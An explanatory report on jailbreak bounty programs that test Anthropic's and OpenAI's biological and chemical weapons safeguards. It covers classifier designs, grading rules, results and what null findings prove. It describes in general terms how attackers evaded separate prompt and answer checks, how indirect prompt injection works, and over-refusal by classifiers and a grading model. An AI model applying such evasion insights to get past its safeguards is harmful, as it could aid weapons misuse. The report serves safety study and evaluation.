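# Bounty programs for universal jailbreaks of AI biological and chemical safeguards

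## What these bounties pay for and how a win is judged

Since 2024, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks of the safeguards that keep their models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak is one attack strategy that does so across many prohibited questions. Each program sets how many questions the strategy must work on, which determines who gets paid and what the company can claim if nobody wins.

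### The safeguards around a current model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a typical set of safeguards. OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that flag or block harmful exchanges. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, a classifier tracks the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity resembles the lead-up to harmful text, the system pauses the output until a separate check clears or blocks it. In all conversations, a fast classifier also picks out anything touching on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then compares the answer with a list of threats. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly make dangerous requests and can restrict or ban them. Vetted life-science organizations can apply for looser limits.

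*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's central layer of safeguards, classifiers trained on synthetic examples that a model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. That version judged the question and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that judges them together. A detector that uses little compute screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activity, and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also describes slower monitoring after the fact, vetting for customers whom the company exempts from the classifiers, and firms hired to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

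Neither company expects any one layer of safeguards to be enough by itself. A stricter classifier also blocks more harmless questions from students and working biologists, a mistake known as over-refusal.

### Why a reusable attack is the main worry

Anthropic and OpenAI design these safeguards mainly to prevent sustained help rather than single harmful answers. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was not trying to block isolated facts that anyone can look up. The biosecurity experts it consulted had said that most of the risk lies in help with long, failure-prone processes. Anthropic assumes that an attacker without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI reasons the same way, and adds that frequent refusals and bans would discourage someone who needs repeated help with troubleshooting.

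According to Sharma and colleagues, such a person needs specific answers that cover nearly every step. The answers also have to be reliable, since a non-expert cannot check them. A universal jailbreak provides all of this and in effect turns the protected model into an unprotected one.

A simple calculation shows why coverage matters so much. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues gave an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps and requires a detailed answer at every one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, ignoring partial answers. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which the researchers acknowledged was a simplification. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because an attack that has worked on nine questions in a domain will probably work on the tenth.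 The need for ten detailed answers then no longer provides the protection the calculation suggests.

Anthropic concedes that this reasoning has a gap, since an attacker might quickly extract a whole plan and carry it out without further help. It set that case aside "provisionally" and said its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. If that case turned out to be realistic, the number of questions one jailbreak can answer would be the wrong thing to measure.

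### Release rules as the reason for the bounties

The bounties grew out of rules the companies set for themselves. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to deploy any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under ASL-3, safeguards must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. A company can hardly show this without having people make such attempts, so Anthropic listed its bounty under several of the standard's criteria, including monitoring and red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, as a precaution, before it had determined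 whether the model crossed the capability threshold.

OpenAI's equivalent is a level it calls High capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. In May, OpenAI (2026) reaffirmed the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

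Anthropic (2026) loosened its commitments when it rewrote the policy in February. It credited the ASL-3 requirement with pushing it to build the classifiers, but it put many of its plans into a roadmap of public goals that it does not count as hard commitments. One goal is to develop a red-teaming method, probably largely automated, that surpasses the combined work of the hundreds of people who took part in its bounty.

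### From application to repair

Bounty programs first vet participants. Applicants to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) submitted a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and those accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings. Anthropic, which runs its program through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, chose its first group based on available time, red-teaming experience and demonstrated ethical judgment.

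Accepted participants receive access to the protected model and a fixed set of ten, eight or five target questions, depending on the program. Sharma and colleagues used questions that would not themselves spread dangerous knowledge, but they also recommended questions that a real attacker would need answered. These aims conflict because the closer a question is to an actual weapons project, the less a company will want to give it to several hundred outsiders. In later campaigns, Anthropic gave participants sample questions along with the grading criteria, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the submissions improved.

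The participant develops an attack, runs it on the target questions and submits the answers. For most of Anthropic's first test, participants could retry once after learning which answers had passed. This feedback is more help than a real attacker would get, since someone without the relevant training cannot easily tell a good answer from a poor one.

Anthropic pays more for attacks that answer more questions in more detail; in May 2025, its bounties ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. OpenAI pays mainly for a complete win and may give smaller awards at its discretion. It raised its top prize from $25,000 to $50,000 in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a skilled person might need about 50 hours to develop a good universal jailbreak, which makes $26,000 equivalent to $520 an hour. It also said that evidence of jailbreaks being worth more than the bounty could undermine the program.

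Last comes repair. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

### Where the likeness to software bounties ends

Anthropic modeled its program on the bug bounties common in software security, where a researcher reports a flaw, an engineer reproduces it, and a patch usually fixes it permanently. With a jailbreak, there is seldom a faulty line of code to correct. Anthropic's quick fix is to have a language model write many variations of the reported attack and then retrain the classifier on them.

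Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty, training on variations of the earlier half and testing on the later half. Retraining the classifier takes under an hour, and it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 11% to 0.53%. However, the retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Attacks that expose a deeper weakness may call for a new kind of defense, which takes weeks or months.

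Anthropic therefore never promised a sealed system. It expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. OpenAI called jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, and it expected more testing to turn up similar ones even after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported. (Ordinary bugs do occur in the code around a classifier. Those can act as jailbreaks too, and an engineer can fix them in the ordinary way.)

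### How an answer passes

Anthropic uses rubric grading to judge submitted answers. Its researchers first put each target question to a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to be useful but not to refuse. A language model then draws up a rubric, a list of the key points that commonly appear in the helpful-only model's answers. A language model scores each submitted answer against the rubric, and the answer passes if it scores at least half the average for the helpful-only answers.

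If the unguarded model averages eight points on a question, four points is a pass and six is a "strong pass". Anthropic's later campaigns set the strong pass at 75% of that average and rewarded it with a bonus. An answer with three points fails, even if one of them is the detail an attacker most needed, because all points count equally.

The 50% threshold is cautious in one respect, since it treats an answer with half the detail as a failure of the safeguards. But participants earn their money once they reach it and have little reason to improve their attacks further, so the scores do not show how good the attacks could have become. The threshold has not always been 50%. In the public challenge that Anthropic summarized in its safeguards report, two questions each had a passing score of 4, but unguarded answers averaged 9.6 on one and 4.4 on the other, so a pass required about 42% of the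 unguarded score on the first and about 91% on the second.

The rubric measures how closely an answer resembles an unguarded model's, which is not quite the same as how dangerous it is. If the unguarded model tends to get a step wrong, an answer earns points for repeating the mistake. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their grader had trouble separating harmless background from usable instruction, and that long answers could earn points through length alone. They concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers. In its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI asked for a prompt that would "successfully answer" the questions but gave no scoring rule.

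### What counts as universal

Anthropic said only that a universal jailbreak must answer "a defined number" of harmful questions when it announced its first bounty of this kind in 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Sharma and colleagues then defined a universal jailbreak as an approach that reliably gets detailed answers to "the vast majority of queries" in a domain, though their test required answers to all ten questions. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited that definition as "a majority of target queries", omitting "vast". In their results, however, they reserved "universal" for attacks that answered all eight of their questions, and they introduced a lesser category, the high-risk vulnerability, for any attack that answered more than five.

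OpenAI's prize rules restrict the attack method more tightly. A single prompt must get the model to answer every question, starting from a clean chat (one with no earlier messages) and without triggering moderation. The GPT-5 program had ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number to five and kept the other conditions.

In an invented submission, a participant runs one attack against eight target questions. Six answers reach half the unguarded score, and two fall short. The table applies each program's rule to this submission as if the program had used eight questions.

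| Rule | What it asks for | Verdict on six of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, high-risk vulnerability | More than five of eight | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, stated definition | A majority | Universal |
| Cunningham and colleagues, results | All eight | Not universal |
| Sharma and colleagues, stated definition | The vast majority, in high detail | Arguable |
| Sharma and colleagues, test | All questions | Not universal |
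| OpenAI, GPT-5 main prize | All questions, one prompt, clean chat, no moderation | No; perhaps a discretionary award |

If the two failed answers had also passed, the attack would be universal by Anthropic's count. OpenAI's prize would also depend on the method. If some questions needed a different prompt, the entry could win only the lesser GPT-5 prize of $10,000 instead of the main prize of $25,000, and triggering a single moderation check would also rule out the main prize. A stricter standard of detail could change the result too. If only two of the eight answers fully matched the unguarded model's detail, the attack would score two out of eight on the stricter measure that Sharma and colleagues reported alongside the 50% one.

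A company can therefore truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even if someone got substantial answers to most of the target questions. For example, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the test of their final system found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

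## Anthropic's bounties and public challenge, 2024 to 2026

### The prototype test

Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. The company already paid researchers through HackerOne for finding safety problems in released models. The new program gave participants access to safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, including university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers. Only 183 took an active part, which meant making at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

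Participants had about two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and reported the cautious end of that range as "over 3,000" hours. They calibrated the logs against participants' own reports of their hours, and warned that this might make the estimate too high.

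None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the result depends partly on which ten questions Anthropic picked. The company paid out $95,000 in all, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about working hours.

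One report looked universal at first, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the software around the classifiers and did not count it. Excluding it was reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part had failed. A few months later, Anthropic said in its safeguards report that it recognizes jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. The finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore holds for the classifiers but not quite for the whole system that participants were attacking.

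To find out which safeguard was blocking the attacks, the researchers replayed a tenth of the participants' queries against different setups. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had distorted their questions so much to get them past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced the share only to about 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

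The prototype was much too strict to release, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also took a lot of computing power to run, because the researchers had built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers were guarding. For the next version they used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote rules that covered only chemical weapons, and greatly expanded the list of harmless topics. This version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than an unguarded model did, and required 23.7% more computation. However, it wrongly blocked 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

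No bounty participant had attacked this cheaper version when Anthropic published the results. Sharma and colleagues had tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single technique in the set got answers to all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks. Anthropic soon tested this with a public challenge.

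### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers of this newer kind. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. On launch day VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported an interface bug that let some people advance through the levels without jailbreaking anything. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

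Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. According to its later safeguards report, the 339 were the people who passed the first level, so presumably more people tried. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, after spending an estimated minimum of 33 hours and an average of 50.

Anthropic judged one of the four attacks to be universal and gave the $20,000 prize to the team behind it, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. Hunter Senft-Grupp's attack was borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and Senft-Grupp had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. Valen Tagliabue, who won the $10,000 prize for finishing first, and Andres Aldana had each passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety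 Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic also paid Senft-Grupp and Aldana, although neither had qualified for a prize. The payments totaled $55,000, so the two received $25,000 between them.

All four entrants ended the week with detailed answers to all eight questions. The ruling is meant to reflect how easily each of them could have gone on to answer a ninth. Nobody moved easily from one question to the next. Anthropic found that participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth, and that the sixth question took everyone at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. This is some evidence against the assumption that an attack that has worked on nine questions will probably work on the tenth.

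Anthropic used Claude as the grader, and it sometimes refused to grade the dangerous material it was given. It refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most of the people affected ran the grader again. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. The company regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

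Anthropic gave two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack:

- As in the first test, participants received feedback that a real attacker would lack, and here it came immediately.
- Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product it could have investigated accounts that kept setting them off, and retrained the classifiers against whatever it found.

Both points are fair, and the 40 rounds of feedback suggest that the first mattered a good deal. But some differences favored the defense. Anthropic's safeguards report notes that the classifiers the company later deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse less, which could make them easier to beat. The challenge was also short. All four full passes came in its last two days, and nobody knows how many more would have followed in a second week.

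### The bounty before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) ran the next program by invitation until 18 May, and it was closer to a final test before a release. Participants attacked an updated set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 rules. (Some secondary pages, such as one on the website ThreatCluster, date this program to May 2026, but Anthropic announced its end on 22 May 2025 and gave the closing day as a Sunday, which 18 May was in 2025 but not in 2026.) According to Anthropic's report on activating the protections, the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, not the chemical weapons that were the subject of the February challenge's questions.

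Anthropic's safeguards report says that the bounty and other red-teaming found "several jailbreaking methods" that could extract information of concern. In most cases the answers were far worse and less complete than those from a model without safeguards, "but this has varied". The company said it had identified effective fixes for all of these methods. It did not say how many there were, or which came from the bounty and which from its own staff and outside partners.

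Anthropic published two related tests. In one, it replayed the attacks from the 2024 bounty that had reached the 50% threshold against the classifiers it was about to release. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood the bounty. This is good evidence that Anthropic had learned from the old attacks, but weaker evidence about new ones, since nobody had designed the replayed attacks to beat the new classifiers.

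Unlike bounty scores, the other test measured how much a jailbreak helps the person who has it. Anthropic gave 24 people with a technical background but no training in biology up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists scored the plans. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks are this weak.

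On 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing bounty on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and public forums.

### Four classifier systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published figures for the later bounty work, comparing four successive classifier systems. Bounty participants had attacked each system with a set of eight CBRN questions. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in the spring 2025 program, so its figures may well include results from that program, though the researchers do not say so.

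| Classifier system | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | Four, averaging 27 hours |
| One classifier reading both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | One, after 100 hours |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None |
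| Internal detector, then a larger classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0050 | None |

Participants reported their own hours. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the discovery rate by dividing the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions) by the number of queries in thousands. For the first system, that is 13 divided by 695, or 0.0187, which is about one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries. They use a rate instead of a count because some systems received far more attacks than others. They also excluded users if the classifiers blocked 5% or less of their queries, since some people might have been using the bounty's access for other purposes.

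The discovery rate fell most sharply between the first system and the second, by a little more than half. Attackers had learned to get around the first system's separate checks by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. The second system, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, checks the prompt, then checks the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. Participants found only one universal jailbreak, and it took 100 hours, though one case is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

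Processing each whole exchange together increased the classifiers' compute use by 50%. The two later systems reduced this by sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial, it refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 44% for the 2024 prototype.

Disguising an exchange also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult but harmless science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the wide gap between the two results suggests that other attacks would lower the score even less.

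Anthropic changed the bounty along with the classifiers. Before the third campaign, it raised the top reward to $35,000 and began multiplying a payout by 1.05 for each strong pass. It increased payouts for universal attacks and reduced them for partial ones. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the earlier ones for practice. It also stopped using credits to meter participants' use of the model.

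These changes make the four rates hard to compare, and they do not all affect the rates in the same direction. Practice and higher pay should lead to stronger attacks, so the third system may be a real improvement on the second even though their rates are nearly identical. Unmetered access probably encouraged people to send more queries for each serious idea, which lowers the rate without any change in the classifiers. Lower pay for partial attacks may also have lowered the rate, since someone whose attack answered six questions had less reason to submit it. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the ones they replaced. The guarded models changed too, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much because the classifiers do most of the blocking. The replay of the 2024 queries supports their view, since refusal training made so little difference there.

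The counts are also small, so the drop from 0.0088 to 0.0050 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries could easily be due to chance. If the final system had been as easy to break as the one before it, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time (treating the finds as independent random events). The evidence for an improvement over the first system is stronger. Together, the three later systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand, which is less than half the first system's rate.

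The last two campaigns produced no universal jailbreaks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, especially because experts working outside the bounty found some for the third system. The final system received an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, less than half of what the public put into the February 2025 challenge. The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier had taken 100 hours, and 1,736 hours is enough for at most 17 attempts of that length.

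## OpenAI's closed bounties and Gray Swan's open competitions

Anthropic published how many queries and hours of work went into its bounty results. OpenAI has run a similar bounty since July 2025, but its announcements give only the rules and prizes. OpenAI also chooses who may take part. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, instead runs open prize competitions in which people attack many models.

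### OpenAI's four rounds

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was the first of four rounds and opened on 17 July 2025. It covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites to carry out tasks.

| Round | Target questions | Prize for one prompt that clears all | Prize for several prompts | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 | From 29 July 2025 |
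| GPT-5 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 | From 16 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | Five, biology | $25,000, later $50,000 | Discretionary | Until 27 July 2026 |
| Standing program, starting with GPT-5.6 | Biology, number not announced | $50,000 | Discretionary | Announced 9 July 2026, no end date |

OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent when it announced the first round. In the agent's system card, OpenAI cited the bounty as part of its case that the agent was safe enough to release. It accepted that someone might find an unknown universal jailbreak after release, but considered the risk "sufficiently minimized". It argued that such jailbreaks would be hard to find and that people who sought dangerous biological information might lose their accounts. It also expected the bounty and its repair team to help it discover and fix any jailbreaks that became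 public. This was a forecast, because bounty testing didn't begin until 12 days after the announcement. Anthropic finished its spring 2025 bounty before releasing Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's repair team handles both bounty reports and jailbreaks that the company finds on social media or in ordinary traffic. The team may reproduce the attack, confirm that the automated checks missed it, and patch the checks. It may also decide that the model needs retraining.

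The GPT-5.5 round was narrower than the first two. OpenAI limited it to Codex Desktop, the desktop application for its coding agent, and included only biology questions. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that OpenAI rated the model High in both biology and chemistry, but a round without a winner would have shown nothing about the chemical safeguards. It might also have shown little about other OpenAI products, since the company's thresholds for acting against an account vary by product, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

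OpenAI has not said how the five questions compare in difficulty with the earlier ten. If all are equally hard, five are easier to clear than ten.

In July 2026 OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 round into a standing private program and doubled the main prize. The increase also applied to GPT-5.5 for its remaining 18 days of testing. OpenAI said it would notify participating researchers of later changes in scope, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the program now covers GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2.

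A standing program suits models that change quickly, because a bounty result for one model may be weak evidence about its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing the next system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both new models and adjusted what they refuse.

### What the rules reward

The main prize in the first three rounds required one prompt that works from a clean chat. Such a prompt contains the whole attack, so it is easy to pass on to someone with no skill at jailbreaking. This requirement fits OpenAI's concern about reusable attacks, but it appears to leave out attacks that depend on a long conversation. OpenAI did include attackers that adjust their approach over several turns in its own tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

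It is somewhat unclear how much a winning attack may vary. The agent's system card describes a "ladder" of steps that participants climb with "a single jailbreak strategy", which can be reworded for each question, but the announcement for the same round calls for one prompt. Under the system card's wording, OpenAI might accept an attack like Hunter Senft-Grupp's in Anthropic's public challenge, which needed substantial changes for some questions, whereas the announcement's wording would place it in the $10,000 tier.

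That lower tier paid for getting all ten questions answered, even if each one took a different prompt. A real attacker who did this would still have all ten answers, and the lack of a reusable prompt would matter only if they had more questions. Since the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI has set the payment for such an attack at its discretion.

OpenAI added the moderation condition in the GPT-5 round. Under the announced rules for ChatGPT agent, an attack could trigger moderation and still win if it cleared all ten questions. The new condition makes sense if triggering moderation usually gets an attacker's account banned. There is some evidence that it can. When OpenAI sent two days of its testers' ChatGPT agent traffic through its enforcement process, staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone who had been active. But a banned attacker can open another account. OpenAI says it has measures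 against this. Whether an attack that fails the moderation condition is harmless depends on how well those measures work, which the main prize does not test.

In the first three rounds, OpenAI offered the main prize only for the first universal jailbreak. If three participants found unrelated universal jailbreaks, OpenAI would owe one of them $25,000 and could decide whether to pay the other two, although all three attacks would need fixing. The rule capped the payments OpenAI promised, at $35,000 in each of the first two rounds. It also gave people less reason to report further jailbreaks, so a count of reports would understate how many exist. Anthropic could calculate a discovery rate because it kept collecting attacks after the first success. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement mentions a reward for "a universal jailbreak", without the word "first", but does not promise to pay every winner.

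Vetting keeps the target questions and any working attacks among people OpenAI has some reason to trust. It also limits how many people attack the system. OpenAI has not announced how many applicants it accepted. It has made applying to the standing program a little easier by no longer asking for a 150-word plan.

Someone outside the program who finds a biological jailbreak is less certain to be paid. OpenAI also runs a general Safety Bug Bounty, but it excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may consider, case by case, flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

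### No public outcome

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a win or a payout in any of the four rounds. When OpenAI announced the standing program, it gave no results from the earlier ones. The jailbreak testing chapters in its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe automated searches and outside testers but do not mention the bounty.

OpenAI gave the bounty its own section in the GPT-5.5 system card. The sentence Mowshowitz quotes about the program is about who may enter, and it appears verbatim in the earlier ChatGPT agent card. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI found and fixed biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, but does not connect them with the bounty.

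Someone may have won without the public knowing, because every participant signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement covered communications as well as findings. A winner could not describe the attack without OpenAI's permission, and perhaps could not mention having won.

The rule changes don't show whether anyone won the earlier prize either. OpenAI might have doubled the prize because nobody had claimed it and the company wanted more effort, or just as easily because it had paid a winner, fixed the weakness and decided that the next jailbreak would be harder to find.

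Even if it were confirmed that nobody won, the result would be hard to interpret. Five people trying for an afternoon and a hundred people trying for a month could both fail, but only the second failure would be much evidence of strong safeguards. For readers to tell the difference, OpenAI would have to publish at least the number of active participants and the hours they spent. It did not even announce when testing would end for the first two rounds.

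### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan's competitions include a 2024 jailbreaking championship and a 2025 challenge, held with the UK AI Security Institute, in which people attacked AI agents. The company also turns attacks from its arena into a benchmark for testing models released later.

OpenAI reported one such test in the GPT-6 Astra system card. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its arenas in the first months of 2026 and ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol and on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. All were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that an agent reads while working for someone else. The agent's user is the victim of these attacks, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

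The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tool use. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful, such as stealing data or making an unauthorized payment. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. Averaged over the scenarios, this chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

These figures sound high partly because they cover 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, and 27.0% to about 2.1%. But scenarios differ, and a few weak ones may account for most of the successes. In those scenarios, the average would greatly understate an attacker's chance of success.

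None of this measures biological or chemical safeguards. The harms that OpenAI lists for the benchmark are data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorized transactions, and the results include no separate biological or chemical score. A model could be very good at resisting hidden instructions on web pages and still answer a dangerous question from its user, since the two defenses may rely on different training and classifiers.

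### What each design can measure

The advantage of testing many models in one contest is that they can be compared. Gray Swan could run the same attacks on two OpenAI models, or on models from competing companies, and see which resisted better. The bounties do not allow this, because the companies used different questions and rules, and different people attacked each system. If nobody won OpenAI's prize, that would not show that its safeguards are stronger than the Anthropic system for which participants found four universal jailbreaks.

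Replayed attacks have their own weakness, though, because nobody has adapted them to the model under test. Gray Swan collected its attacks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and people who had spent a month studying Astra might well have done better than 8.5%. The replay can also exaggerate progress if the attacks were built to beat older models. OpenAI gives this explanation for the results of a separate test with biological prompts, in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of one high-risk set and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%.

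A bounty on one system gives participants time to learn its weaknesses, and some serious attacks are only found that way. In Anthropic's program, each high-risk vulnerability took participants tens of thousands of queries or more to find. A benchmark that allows 15 attempts per scenario would probably miss vulnerabilities this hard to find.

A closed bounty can also use more sensitive questions than an open contest, because the organizer vets everyone who sees them. OpenAI keeps its questions secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they are more sensitive.

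## The debate over what the results prove and how the bounties are run

Anthropic's last two published bounty campaigns ended without a universal jailbreak. People disagree about how much this proves, how secret the bounties should be, how large the prizes should be, and whether it is wise to pay people to extract weapons knowledge at all.

### What finding nothing proves

A null result limits how easy universal jailbreaks can be to find. Suppose participants search for 3,000 hours, roughly what Anthropic reported for its first test, and find nothing. If finds come at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none is e^(−3,000r). That chance falls to 5% when 3,000r is about 3, which is a rate of about one find per 1,000 hours. This rate is the 95% upper limit, because any higher rate would have produced at least one find more than 95% of the time.

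At the limit of one find per 1,000 hours, ten people working 100 hours each would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. The 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's final system give a weaker limit of about one find per 580 hours.

The calculation also treats all hours as equally skilled. If only 150 of the 3,000 hours came from people capable of succeeding, the limit for those people would be one find per 50 hours. Persistence matters too, because a hundred people who each give up after ten hours may never get as far as one person who keeps going. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first test averaged about 16 hours each, based on a total of 3,000 hours, while the only universal jailbreak of its exchange classifier took 100 hours.

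Anthropic has published direct evidence of this problem. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third of the company's four classifier systems. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, although it took "substantial effort and automated tools". They don't report how many hours the experts spent, so readers can't calculate the experts' rate of discovery. But the bounty clearly measured what its own participants could do, which was less than the best attackers could do.

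The companies can reply that they never claimed more than this. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model and that it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find them. Null results can provide much stronger evidence that jailbreaks take effort to find than that none exist. They leave open how much effort a skilled attacker would need, since an expert with automated tools may need far fewer hours than the average participant.

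For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Two days earlier, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Both findings can be true, because getting some information out of a model is much easier than getting reliable help.

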